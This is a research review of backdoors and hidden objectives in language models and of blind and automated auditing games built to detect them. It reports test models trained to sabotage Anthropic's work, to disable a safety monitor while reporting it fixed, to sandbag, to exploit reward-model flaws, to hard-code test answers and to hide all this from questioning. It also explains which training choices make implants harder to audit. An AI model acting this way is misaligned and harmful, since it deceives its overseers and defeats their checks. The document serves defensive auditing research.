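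In this game, a rarer backdoor is easier to catch, which is the opposite of random testing. The defender already has a suspicious input to check, so it doesn't need to find the trigger by chance. The method in the proof uses the function's answers to many random inputs to predict its answer to the suspicious input, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. It repeats this with fresh random inputs and takes a majority vote. A rare backdoor seldom affects the random inputs, so the defender can use more of them for each prediction. If the backdoor affects one input in a billion, each prediction can use about 200 million random inputs.

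The flexibility of the class matters because an inflexible one leaves the attacker little room to change isolated answers. In a very flexible class, the attacker can take a set of inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible and change the answer to just one, and nobody could detect the change from the other answers. For standard neural networks, the VC dimension grows at least about as fast as the number of weights. With a trillion weights, the theorem would guarantee a useful defense only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a trillion. This is a worst-case figure for everything such a network could compute, and models produced by ordinary training may be much more regular.

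### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, which makes it too slow for large problems. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked which classes a defender can protect efficiently, provided the backdoor is rare enough. A defender can protect any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples, by using that algorithm to make the predictions. They also constructed a class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, in an idealized setting where every program can consult the same table of random bits.

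An efficient defender loses when the model can be any logic circuit of reasonable size, a class that covers almost any practical computation on inputs of fixed length. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning programs can be scrambled so that no efficient test can tell apart two with the same behavior. The attacker changes the circuit's answer to a single input, the trigger, and then scrambles the circuit. No efficient defender can then do noticeably better than guessing, even when the input it is examining is the trigger. By the earlier theorem, a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win the same game, so the defender loses here only because its computing power is limited.

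Small decision trees, by contrast, are easy to defend if all inputs are equally likely. In a decision tree, each input follows a branch of yes-or-no questions to an answer. Only about one random input in a billion reaches the end of a given branch with thirty questions. A rare backdoor must therefore involve a long branch in either the original tree or the altered one, and random inputs seldom follow a long branch in a small original tree. The defender only has to count the questions and reject the input if there are too many, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

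The researchers call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the model arrived at its answer, without needing to learn what the answer should have been. They would like to find similar defenses for other models, but this is difficult even for simple logical formulas. They give an example of a formula with a backdoor in which every part regularly receives every possible combination of inputs, so searching individual parts for unusual activity would find nothing.

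These results assume a random trigger, which limits what an auditor can conclude from them. An attacker who uses a password chooses the trigger, which is against the rules of the game. The assumption fits somewhat better if the attacker needs the model to act in situations that other people create, as with many secret loyalties, though even then the attacker chooses the type of situation. Real defenders may also have more information than defenders in the game. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone with the secret key the attacker used to build the circuit in their example could easily detect its trigger. Training records might similarly expose an implant that is impossible to find in the weights.

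A result about another kind of attack also suggests that the defender gains from acting after the input arrives. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) studied inputs that fool a model nobody has tampered with. They constructed a task for which a defense that does extra computation on each batch of inputs withstands attackers that no fixed model could withstand, even one trained on the same budget. The task is artificial and the proof relies on several advanced cryptographic tools, so the result shows only that such an advantage is possible.

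### From existence proofs to real audits

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a sufficiently skilled attacker can make certain backdoors undetectable in certain models. This is narrower than their conclusion that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". An audit could still catch nearly every implant anyone actually makes, consistent with their theorems. Their warning is fair, though, for a buyer who has to rule out every possible backdoor in a model from an untrusted supplier.

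None of the white-box proofs covers a conventionally trained transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. In that setting, the attacker has to imitate random numbers. A transformer has many layers, and training changes nearly all its weights, so they no longer follow any simple distribution. This makes it hard to prove an implant undetectable, but it also leaves the auditor without an exact description of clean weights.

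Kalavasis and colleagues avoid the problem by scrambling the finished model. Their white-box result allows any training method, and they extend the approach to language models by also assuming that the attacker can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. However, honest developers must scramble their models too, or the scrambling would stand out. The researchers argue that companies have reasons to do this, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data, but a buyer could refuse scrambled models. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of scrambling far too inefficient to be practical. Another approach builds cryptographic functions into a transformer so that no efficient search can find an input that triggers the backdoor, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this approach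 falls short of full white-box undetectability.

The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues covers the networks closest to ordinary deep networks. It shows that even an auditor with all the weights and unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing. The result applies only to networks whose first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The remaining layers must not shrink or stretch differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the auditor's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a million numbers compressed to a thousand, that is about 3 percent.

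For any input, this backdoor lets the attacker produce a quite different input that the model treats as nearly the same, but it doesn't let them choose the model's answer. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, the model's internal representations of an ankle boot picture and an altered version of it were much more similar than those of the original and a picture of another ankle boot. Clean networks of this kind also have such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker knows one because they chose the difference between its two inputs first and built the random layer around it. Finding a pair wouldn't give an auditor proof of tampering, since the main difference between the attacker's network and a clean one is what the attacker knows.

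### Who could use these methods

All these constructions require control over the training program, its random numbers or the finished weights, which an insider or a supplier might have but someone who plants text on the public internet does not. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning training data would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because statistical methods can detect traces of the poisoning. A capable attacker may also see no need for cryptography if nobody runs the audits that would catch simpler implants. The 2025 tampering with DeepSeek R1, for instance, required only text in public code repositories.

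How well the black-box proof protects an implant also depends on what the attacker wants it to do. A signature backdoor, like a password, requires someone with the key to prepare every input meant to trigger it. That suits a fraudster selling loan approvals but not an attacker who wants to influence the public. The proof offers little protection to an implant that responds to ordinary conversations, because an auditor can in principle write one that triggers it. It offers much more to a loyalty that stays dormant until its principal sends a signed instruction.

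Even then, the signature check has to be somewhere in the weights. Whether an auditor would recognize it among billions of other weights depends on how well detectors work on real models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that some lattice-based checks fit into a network only four layers deep. They expect these checks to look more natural than a general-purpose one, but could not prove them undetectable. Comparing the model with a trusted reference model would narrow the search, but a customer has no such reference if the supplier built the model from scratch.

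### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing one to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The paper borrows a technique from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers, which wraps around at some maximum like a clock, gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for 20 + u and 30 − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55 percent of the time, so the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common result. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

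The same idea works against a backdoor because the attacker cannot predict which questions the model will receive. Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of an input doesn't give this protection, because an attacker can corrupt the answers to everything near a chosen input without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead spread their questions over the whole range of ordinary inputs, where an accurate model must be right most of the time. They need only black-box access, and they assume nothing about the attacker's model except what the buyer can check, such as its accuracy.

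The proofs require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern. They cover tasks in which the answer is close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and some yes-or-no tasks, including those where the answer depends on only a few features. The procedure must also take fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch, since otherwise the buyer could just train one. Estimating a house's price could qualify if the price is roughly a weighted sum of the house's features. Writing a computer program or advising a voter could not, because nobody knows how to break such a request into random questions whose answers can be recombined.

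## Blind auditing games with human investigators

The proofs cover only small or unusual networks, so researchers have to test by experiment how well people find implants in working language models. In a blind auditing game, a red team trains a model with a hidden behavior and gives it to a blue team that knows neither the behavior nor how the red team produced it. The blue team investigates under set rules about access and time, then submits its conclusions, which a referee compares with the truth. Some games also include clean models, so that the blue team can lose by raising false alarms.

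The blue team has to work blind because almost any method looks good to someone who knows the answer. A researcher who knows that a model slips chocolate into recipes can search its internal activity for signals about chocolate, and will probably find some. An auditor who doesn't know has to pick out those signals from thousands of others. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried several more methods after their game had ended and everyone knew which models were compromised. They warn that success at that stage is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

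### Queries alone against weights and training data

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes the game that inspired later ones. The implanted objective was to exploit flaws in reward models. Developers can't ask people to rate every answer an assistant gives in training, so they train a second model, the reward model, to imitate human ratings. They then adjust the assistant until its answers score highly. An assistant that learns the reward model's mistakes can score well with answers people wouldn't want.

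The red team made up 52 such mistakes. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish, and lower scores to health advice that told people to see a doctor. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, and new ones that the researchers introduced only during testing. The behaviors had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly scored them highly, so Marks and colleagues concluded that the model was pursuing high scores in general. At first the model readily gave this reason when asked, so they also trained it not to.

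Four blue teams investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three had its weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send queries. After letting the teams investigate freely, the organizers showed every team one of the 52 behaviors and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to identify errors in reward models as the cause and list all 52 behaviors.

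The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data won, and the team that could only query the model failed. Each winning team found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' mistakes, and could then read the list of mistakes there or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. The best team reached those documents after 90 minutes of one researcher's work. The red team had taken months to build the model, partly because it had to invent techniques, which a later attacker could reuse.

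In the 90-minute search, the auditors used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, some of which respond to a recognizable concept. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, noted which components became active, and checked which training texts activated the same components. This seemed to extract knowledge the model was trained to conceal. But Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data using the same sentence worked equally well, because the crucial documents also discussed AI systems behaving badly.

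The autoencoder did have an advantage over text search when the researchers started from an odd behavior and looked for its cause. When the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the data for chocolate omelettes turned up only more recipes. But some of the autoencoder's components that were active while the model wrote the recipe concerned reward models' mistakes, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear.

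The losing team had neither the weights nor the data, so its loss doesn't show how much each one matters. Marks and colleagues call access to the data crucial, but they advise against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team that could only query the model. A commenter on their post also doubted that this team was as good at extracting secrets as professional jailbreakers, who specialize in getting models to break their rules.

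The red team also gave the auditors unusually helpful data, a representative sample that included documents explaining the objective in plain language. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that auditors in a real case may have nothing comparable. Marks told VentureBeat that such an objective would be difficult to implant without extensive access to the training process. Someone with that much access might also influence which data the auditors receive.

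### How durable the black-box clues were

Querying the model did reveal some information. When the auditors wrote the opening words of its answer, it sometimes mentioned that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. It produced information about reward models' mistakes in 1.2 percent of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4 percent when it continued a third-person description of the assistant's odd behavior. At the higher rate, 25 samples give a 95 percent chance of at least one such clue, although an auditor still has to recognize it.

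These clues came partly from the way the red team built the model. With no prompt, the model wrote about reward models' mistakes in 2.4 percent of samples. One of the researchers called this an artifact of the training and expected the rate to be close to zero if the same documents had been mixed into pretraining.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the test model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They used an automated interrogator to train the model against confessing. Afterwards it almost never revealed its objective, even to an interrogator that already knew it. Neither of the sampling techniques revealed the objective in 100 samples, although the training had not targeted them. This is a clear change from the original model only for the third-person technique, which had worked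 in 11.4 percent of samples. At that rate, 100 failures in a row would be practically impossible. The other technique had worked in only 1.2 percent of samples, so 100 failures would be unsurprising even if its rate had not changed.

One internal component still looked promising. It became active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended a film or quoted a country's population for no reason, and when the model read the documents about reward models. But it also responded to chemistry. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run a new auditing game and say they don't know whether the component would have led a blue team to the objective.

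The original and the replication differ in base model and training method, so the extra concealment training may not explain all of the difference in their results. Within the replication, though, both sampling techniques worked before that training and failed after it. An auditor who can only query the model should therefore expect one with this training to leak much less than the original did.

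### Telling compromised models from clean ones

All four teams in the March 2025 game examined the same compromised model, so nobody could measure false alarms. In two later games, auditors received five models each, some clean, and the results were nearly opposite.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and to work normally for other people. Two learned mainly from examples of subtle sabotage and the third from examples of blatant sabotage. The researchers call these models overt because none was trained to evade an audit. The test also included two versions that were not trained to sabotage.

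An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations from roughly 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models from the results. He classified all five correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by tossing a coin for each model. He put the chance of being compromised at more than 97 percent for the saboteurs and less than 50 percent for the clean models.

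The evidence was clear. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, the blatant saboteur disabled the monitor's ability to detect anything and reported that it was fixed. One of the others wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Yet the agent's summary and average scores exposed only the blatant saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but they were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehavior. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

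Bowman missed some evidence too. When the researchers had one saboteur continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

A saboteur whose damage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, because no single conversation would prove sabotage. The auditor would have to measure whether the model did worse work on average for Anthropic, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents do this effectively. A model that recognized tests could also behave well until it was deployed. The result is still reassuring about attackers who don't expect an audit or don't know how to hide from one.

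Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game about sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability on a test. A sandbagging model could pass a safety test by appearing too weak to be dangerous. Two of their five models, code-named Cedar and Oak, sandbagged unless the prompt contained a secret cue. Cedar imitated a weaker model on a wide range of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises.

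Of the three clean models, Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes changed languages in the middle of its reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of a small public model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team of three or four people had the weights but no training data. Their trusted reference was the same small model that the red team had disguised as Yew.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and inspect their internal activity, but not train them. They got one model out of five right. They correctly flagged Oak, but also flagged all three clean models and wrongly concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. They gave a 95 percent chance that Yew was sandbagging, when it was their own reference model in disguise. They had expected a larger model to be more capable, so its ordinary failures looked deliberate.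 The scoring rules also rewarded extreme confidence, which probably pushed their estimates up.

In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models, which raised their score to two out of five. Guessing by coin toss would average two and a half. But with only five models, it would get one or none right 19 percent of the time, so even the first-phase score could be bad luck.

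### Which methods worked on the hidden abilities

Reading transcripts and trying different prompts did more harm than good. The blue team hoped that the right prompt would restore a sandbagging model's missing ability. But some irrelevant prompts raised the scores of clean models just as much, and Cedar improved less than the trusted reference did. An automated transcript reader rated Baobab as especially suspicious, treating a score of almost exactly 50 percent as a possible sign of deliberate underperformance.

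Probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, did better. In this case, researchers trained them to distinguish honest statements from deceptive ones. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the probe for Oak didn't work at all. The blue team saw the warning about Cedar but didn't trust the probes enough to act on it.

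The most useful method was to train a model briefly on one correct worked example of a task and see how much its score rose. Taylor and colleagues found that this restored the full ability of both sandbagging models on the tasks where they used it. During the game, it exposed Cedar and helped clear Maple of sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time before trying it on the hacking exercises. With no new evidence from those exercises, they lowered their estimate of how likely Oak was to be sandbagging, and misclassified it. Later tests showed that the method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

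Even this method raised false alarms. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted reference gained as much on another test. A clean model may also have room to improve, so auditors can't always tell from the size of the gain whether a model was sandbagging.

The blue team in the UK game spent far more human time than Bowman and had access to the weights, but did much worse. This is probably because the saboteurs Bowman audited did things no clean model would do, while the sandbagging models gave wrong answers, which every model sometimes does. More queries or better access to the weights would not by themselves show whether a wrong answer was deliberate. The auditor needs a method that affects implanted sandbagging and ordinary weakness differently, and brief training did this only partly.

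### What a hint is worth

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave blue teams pairs of similar models, one compromised and one clean, and asked them to identify the compromised model and what was wrong with it. There were six rounds, two with small image classifiers and four with small language models, and the red team supplied hints.

In the first round, the compromised classifier labeled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. On ordinary pictures, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.4 percent on average. The best method made small, calculated changes to pictures and measured how badly these disrupted each model's answers. It identified the compromised model 82 percent of the time without a hint, and every time once the blue team learned that the poisoned training data contained too many trucks. Adding random noise to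 the pictures worked 58 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Even the best method never revealed that the triangle was the trigger.

The blue team needed more help with the language models. In one round, the weights were unchanged, but a hidden instruction in the prompt told the model to use private information about the user. The blue team extracted the whole instruction without a hint. In the other three rounds, the red team altered the weights so that one model offered cures for incurable diseases, another promoted Tide detergent and a third had no knowledge of Harry Potter. Standard benchmarks gave weak signals for the first two and none for the third.

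The auditors used hints to decide where to look. After a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer, they noticed that one model wrote happier endings, though they never worked out the full behavior. When asked about laundry, a model promoted Tide, but most attempts to find this behavior in its internals failed. The auditors needed a strong hint to discover that one model lacked knowledge of Harry Potter, which they did by comparing how well the two models predicted book titles. The medical round also had an accidental clue, because the red team's training method left extra modules in the compromised model but not in its twin.

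The models were small, and Balappanawar and colleagues had limited time and computing power, so a well-funded auditor might need fewer hints. Still, the rounds suggest that a clean twin is not enough when the auditor doesn't know which of many possible topics to ask about. In practice, a hint might come from a user's complaint, a whistleblower or a good guess about who would want to tamper with the model.

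In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street posed a similar problem to the public by hiding backdoors in three language models and challenging people to find the triggers. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants had the complete weights and could query the models and read their internal activity. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the entrant tushard, relays the official results: about 15 people solved a small practice model, and three fully solved the first large one. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

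The practice trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but a general mention of pi often worked too. This helps an auditor, because an approximate guess may be enough to activate the backdoor. Many entrants were limited by computing power. The large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights each. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an account of partial success with white-box methods, notes that an average user could not run a model of that size at full precision. The results are therefore better evidence of what skilled amateurs can do than of what a developer with its own data center can do.

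### Which side the rules help

Every result is uncertain because there were so few teams and models, but this uncertainty doesn't favor either side. If each team with weights and data had only a 37 percent chance of solving the March 2025 game, all three would succeed about 5 percent of the time. Someone who judged each model correctly 55 percent of the time would also have about a 5 percent chance of matching Bowman's perfect score. Organizers can't repeat a game with the same people, who already know the answer. Automated auditors can start each game without that knowledge, which makes it possible to test many more models.

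Auditors who are told that there may be something to find are more likely to find it, but they are also more suspicious of clean models. Real auditors will rarely start with such a strong expectation. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) told auditors of research records that each record had an even chance of containing sabotage. They calculated that if the true share were 1 percent, only about 1.6 percent of flagged audits would involve real sabotage. The organizers of the March 2025 game also helped the teams by showing them one of the behaviors they had to explain.

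Researchers choose objectives that a referee can grade, and this can help either side. A model with dozens of odd habits gives auditors many chances to notice something, whereas a narrow secret loyalty may appear only in rare conversations. The UK game also required a sandbagging model to lose at least 10 percentage points on some test, which ruled out smaller, less noticeable shortfalls. But triggers designed as puzzles may be harder to find than those of an attacker who needs the model to act in ordinary conversations.

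The training method can affect an audit's outcome as much as the objective does. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits tended to succeed more often on test models that talked more often about their planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results from auditing games can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model. Researchers have made most test models so far with quick, narrow fine-tuning, which probably makes the hidden objectives easier to detect than one that an insider carefully worked into the main training.

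Most games also favor the auditor by giving the attacker only one attempt. The UK game is a partial exception because it began with a practice round, in which the red team made little effort. The blue team caught one of two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours, was moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The red team then changed its training method, partly because of that result, and gave two of the clean models strange habits. The blue team did worse in the first phase of the final game, although it had four times as many hours. A real attacker could improve the implant in the same way but usually cannot control how clean models behave, so the decline overstates what an attacker gains from a second attempt. The rules also held the red team back by forbidding it to train its models against detectors that read internal activity.

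Some rules make auditors look weaker than they are. The blue team in the UK game was not allowed to try to identify the public models the suspects came from, even though comparing a suspect with its original might have exposed the changes. It also had to stop after 240 person-hours, before trying its best method on Oak. A developer auditing its own model would normally have the earlier versions and could postpone the release until the tests were finished.

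## Automated auditors tested on models with known hidden behaviors

An automated auditor is a language model that runs the investigation itself. Researchers can repeat its audits hundreds of times, change one feature of the implant or the method, and measure the effect.

The automated auditor is told to find out what the suspect model is hiding. It sends messages, reads the answers, writes down possible explanations and designs new tests to check them. In *AuditBench*, published in February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the auditor. They let it continue until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made it submit ten guesses.

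In one case, the audited model gave only positive feedback to users who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, so ordinary questions did not reveal the behavior. The auditor used a tool that makes the model write user messages, and in some of them the user claimed to be an Anthropic researcher. The auditor then tested how the model treated staff from different AI companies and correctly reported the favoritism. It succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts on this model and 15 of 16 on another version, but it rarely found the behavior through chat alone.

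### How success depended on the implant

All 56 models started as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and played the part of PRISM-4, an assistant from an invented company. Each had one of 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary answers. Others appear only in particular situations, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or hiding messages about AI welfare in text the model believes will become training data.

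Half of the models learned their behavior from conversations in which an assistant demonstrated it. The other half learned it from documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaved this way. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their summary of the study that the document-trained models at first confessed in response to about 51 percent of test prompts, and the demonstration-trained models to about 9 percent. They then trained every model not to confess. The mild version of this training used answers with the confessions edited out, and the strong version also penalized the original confessions. After the strong version, confession rates were about 2 percent for document-trained models and 1 percent for demonstration-trained ones.

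With chat alone, the auditor identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of its attempts. The researchers then tried 12 tools, one at a time. Three simple techniques made no difference when the auditor operated them itself: writing the first words of the model's answer, having the model write the user's message, and having it continue raw text. But success rose to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent when a second language model supplied up to 100 varied prompts at once for the same techniques.

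The best tool had the model continue raw text, and it succeeded 58.0 percent of the time overall. On document-trained models, it succeeded 86.6 percent of the time after mild concealment training and 82.6 percent after strong, perhaps because those models had learned about their behavior from similar text. Since the four groups contained equal numbers of models, its success rate on demonstration-trained models was only about 31 percent.

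The auditor did worst on models trained on demonstrations and given strong concealment training. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded on them 22.2 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent on models trained on documents and given mild concealment training. On the hardest models to audit, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

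Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on document-trained models with mild concealment training. After strong concealment training, the auditor's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone, although that training had targeted only what the models wrote.

### What a little more effort bought the attacker

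The models that were hardest to audit took modest extra effort to train. Both versions of the concealment training began with automated attempts to extract confessions, and the strong version mainly made further use of the resulting confessions. Demonstrations don't obviously take more effort to produce than documents either. Sheshadri and colleagues used 6,000 demonstration conversations per behavior, compared with 40,000 documents.

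Together, these two choices cut the auditor's average success rate by more than half. If each attempt on one of the hardest models had an independent 22.2 percent chance of success, the auditor would need about three attempts to get back to 51 percent. One audit by a small model is cheap, so the auditor could easily afford three. The study measures success rates but not what each side spent, so it is unclear whether the attacker spent more or less than three audits would cost.

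Assuming that attempts are independent also makes the auditor look better than it is. The auditor finds some behaviors almost every time and others almost never, and repeating an audit that never works wastes money. Finding those behaviors requires a better method. Three attempts also produce thirty guesses, most of them wrong, that someone has to check. Since every model in the study had a hidden behavior, the results don't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none.

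Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with mild concealment training, so some of the drop may have occurred because the tools suited easier targets. But nobody trained the models specifically to resist the best tool. The earlier rebuilding of Anthropic's reward-model test model suggests that the tool's success may not last, because concealment training there stopped leaks through raw text without targeting them.

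The attacker's type of access may also matter. Planting text on the public internet resembles the document method, while an insider who can alter fine-tuning conversations can use demonstrations. If the pattern in *AuditBench* holds outside the laboratory, access to fine-tuning lets the attacker implant an objective that is both more precise and harder to find.

An attacker can also leave accidental clues. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, in their first set of models, many of those with strong concealment training sometimes wrote the user's reply after finishing their own answer. They traced this to a mistake in the training data, corrected it, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. A real attacker might not notice such a mistake, and an auditor could then see that something was wrong without knowing what the model was hiding.

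### When the auditor misses evidence in front of it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the auditor. A language model that knew the hidden behavior judged whether each tool's output pointed to that behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The auditor often made poor use of the techniques available to it. In two thirds of the attempts where it could make the model continue raw text, it never did so. When it could write the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. This explains why the same techniques worked much better once a second model supplied the prompts.

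Other tools distracted the auditor. Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic, generates test conversations and scores them for signs of misbehavior. When the auditor could read summaries of Petri's 50 highest-scoring conversations, its success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. It questioned the suspect model about a third as often, and in half of these audits it used its questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped it identify models that agree with users who are wrong (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17), but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64, down from 60).

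The auditor did worse with an intervention meant to make the models more honest, succeeding only 22.3 percent of the time. The intervention led the models to falsely confess to misbehavior, and the auditor pursued these leads.

The auditor didn't always form the right hypothesis, even with good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

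The automated agent in the Sonnet 4.5 sabotage audit had the same weakness. In these cases, the evidence had reached the auditor, so a more capable auditor should do better without any new tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how researchers package a tool may matter less as agents improve. But better judgment won't help if the behavior never appears during the audit.

### A loyalty to one politician

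In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger tested auditors on a behavior that appears much more rarely, a model's narrow loyalty to one politician. They trained this loyalty into versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights.

They tested the models on new conversations written by a language model that had not written any of the training data. Models of all three sizes showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of conversations that met the conditions. The rate was at most 2.5 percent when the user either held no extreme views or was extreme but opposed the politician, and at most 1 percent when an extreme user supported somebody else. A language model scored the conversations and agreed with human labels on 45 of 50. All five errors were false detections, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

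This flexibility made the loyalty harder to train. It took about 60,000 conversations to work 70 percent of the time. Lamerton and Roger also trained the 7-billion-weight model to respond to one fixed phrase with one fixed sentence, and this backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples.

The auditors had five fixed black-box methods: questioning the model directly, writing the first words of its answer, writing the first words of a supposedly private note, having it continue raw text, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each method got 30 attempts per model at each of the five levels of knowledge, or 150 in all. The table shows how many revealed the loyalty. In the first three rows, about 65 percent of the training data was poisoned. In the last three, Lamerton and Roger lowered that share by adding more ordinary conversations.

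| Model | Levels 1–3: politician unknown | Level 4: politician known | Level 5: politician and condition known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 7 billion weights | 0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 32 billion weights | 0% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| 7 billion, 12.5% poisoned | 0% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 7 billion, 6.25% poisoned | 0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 7 billion, 3.125% poisoned | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

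At level three, auditors knew the activating condition but not the politician, and knowing the condition did not help them. At level four, the best result for any single method was 17 percent, from directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model.

These are rates per attempt, so the level-four results are better for the auditor than they look. To have about a 95 percent chance of seeing the loyalty at least once, an auditor would need about 50 attempts at a 6.0 percent rate and about 90 at 3.3 percent. Even where all 150 attempts failed, the true rate could be 1 or 2 percent, and a larger audit could then find the loyalty.

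An auditor would have trouble recognizing a correct answer. Models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden objectives, so an answer counted only if it correctly identified the politician, the kind of user and the encouragement of extreme action. The automated judge flagged 106 answers across all the audits, and a human check confirmed only 71 of them. Lamerton and Roger could make that check because they knew the right answer. An auditor at level one or two would have many confessions to different loyalties and no easy way to tell which was real.

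Petri did no better. Lamerton and Roger ran it 20 times on each model at each level, and up to level four it gave compromised and untouched models similar scores. At level five, human readers saw loyal behavior in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the three compromised models. But they also saw it in 70 percent of conversations with the smallest untouched model, more than with its compromised counterpart, because an extreme enough conversation can make a weak model express loyalty it was never trained to have.

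The implanted loyalties may also have been hard to find partly because they were unreliable. Even when Petri was told both the politician and the condition, it often failed to trigger the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger conclude that their training made the behavior especially narrow, and think an attacker with better data could make it more reliable. That might help the attacker influence more users, but it would also give a well-informed auditor more chances to see the behavior.

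### What a hint saves

In principle, an auditor without hints can test every plausible pair of principal and condition. Lamerton and Roger propose comparing how often the behavior appears for each combination, but warn that searching even a moderately broad range would take too much computing power. With 1,000 possible principals, 50 possible conditions and 20 Petri runs per pair, the auditor would need a million runs. A hint that revealed the condition would reduce this to 20,000, and one that revealed the principal would reduce it to 1,000.

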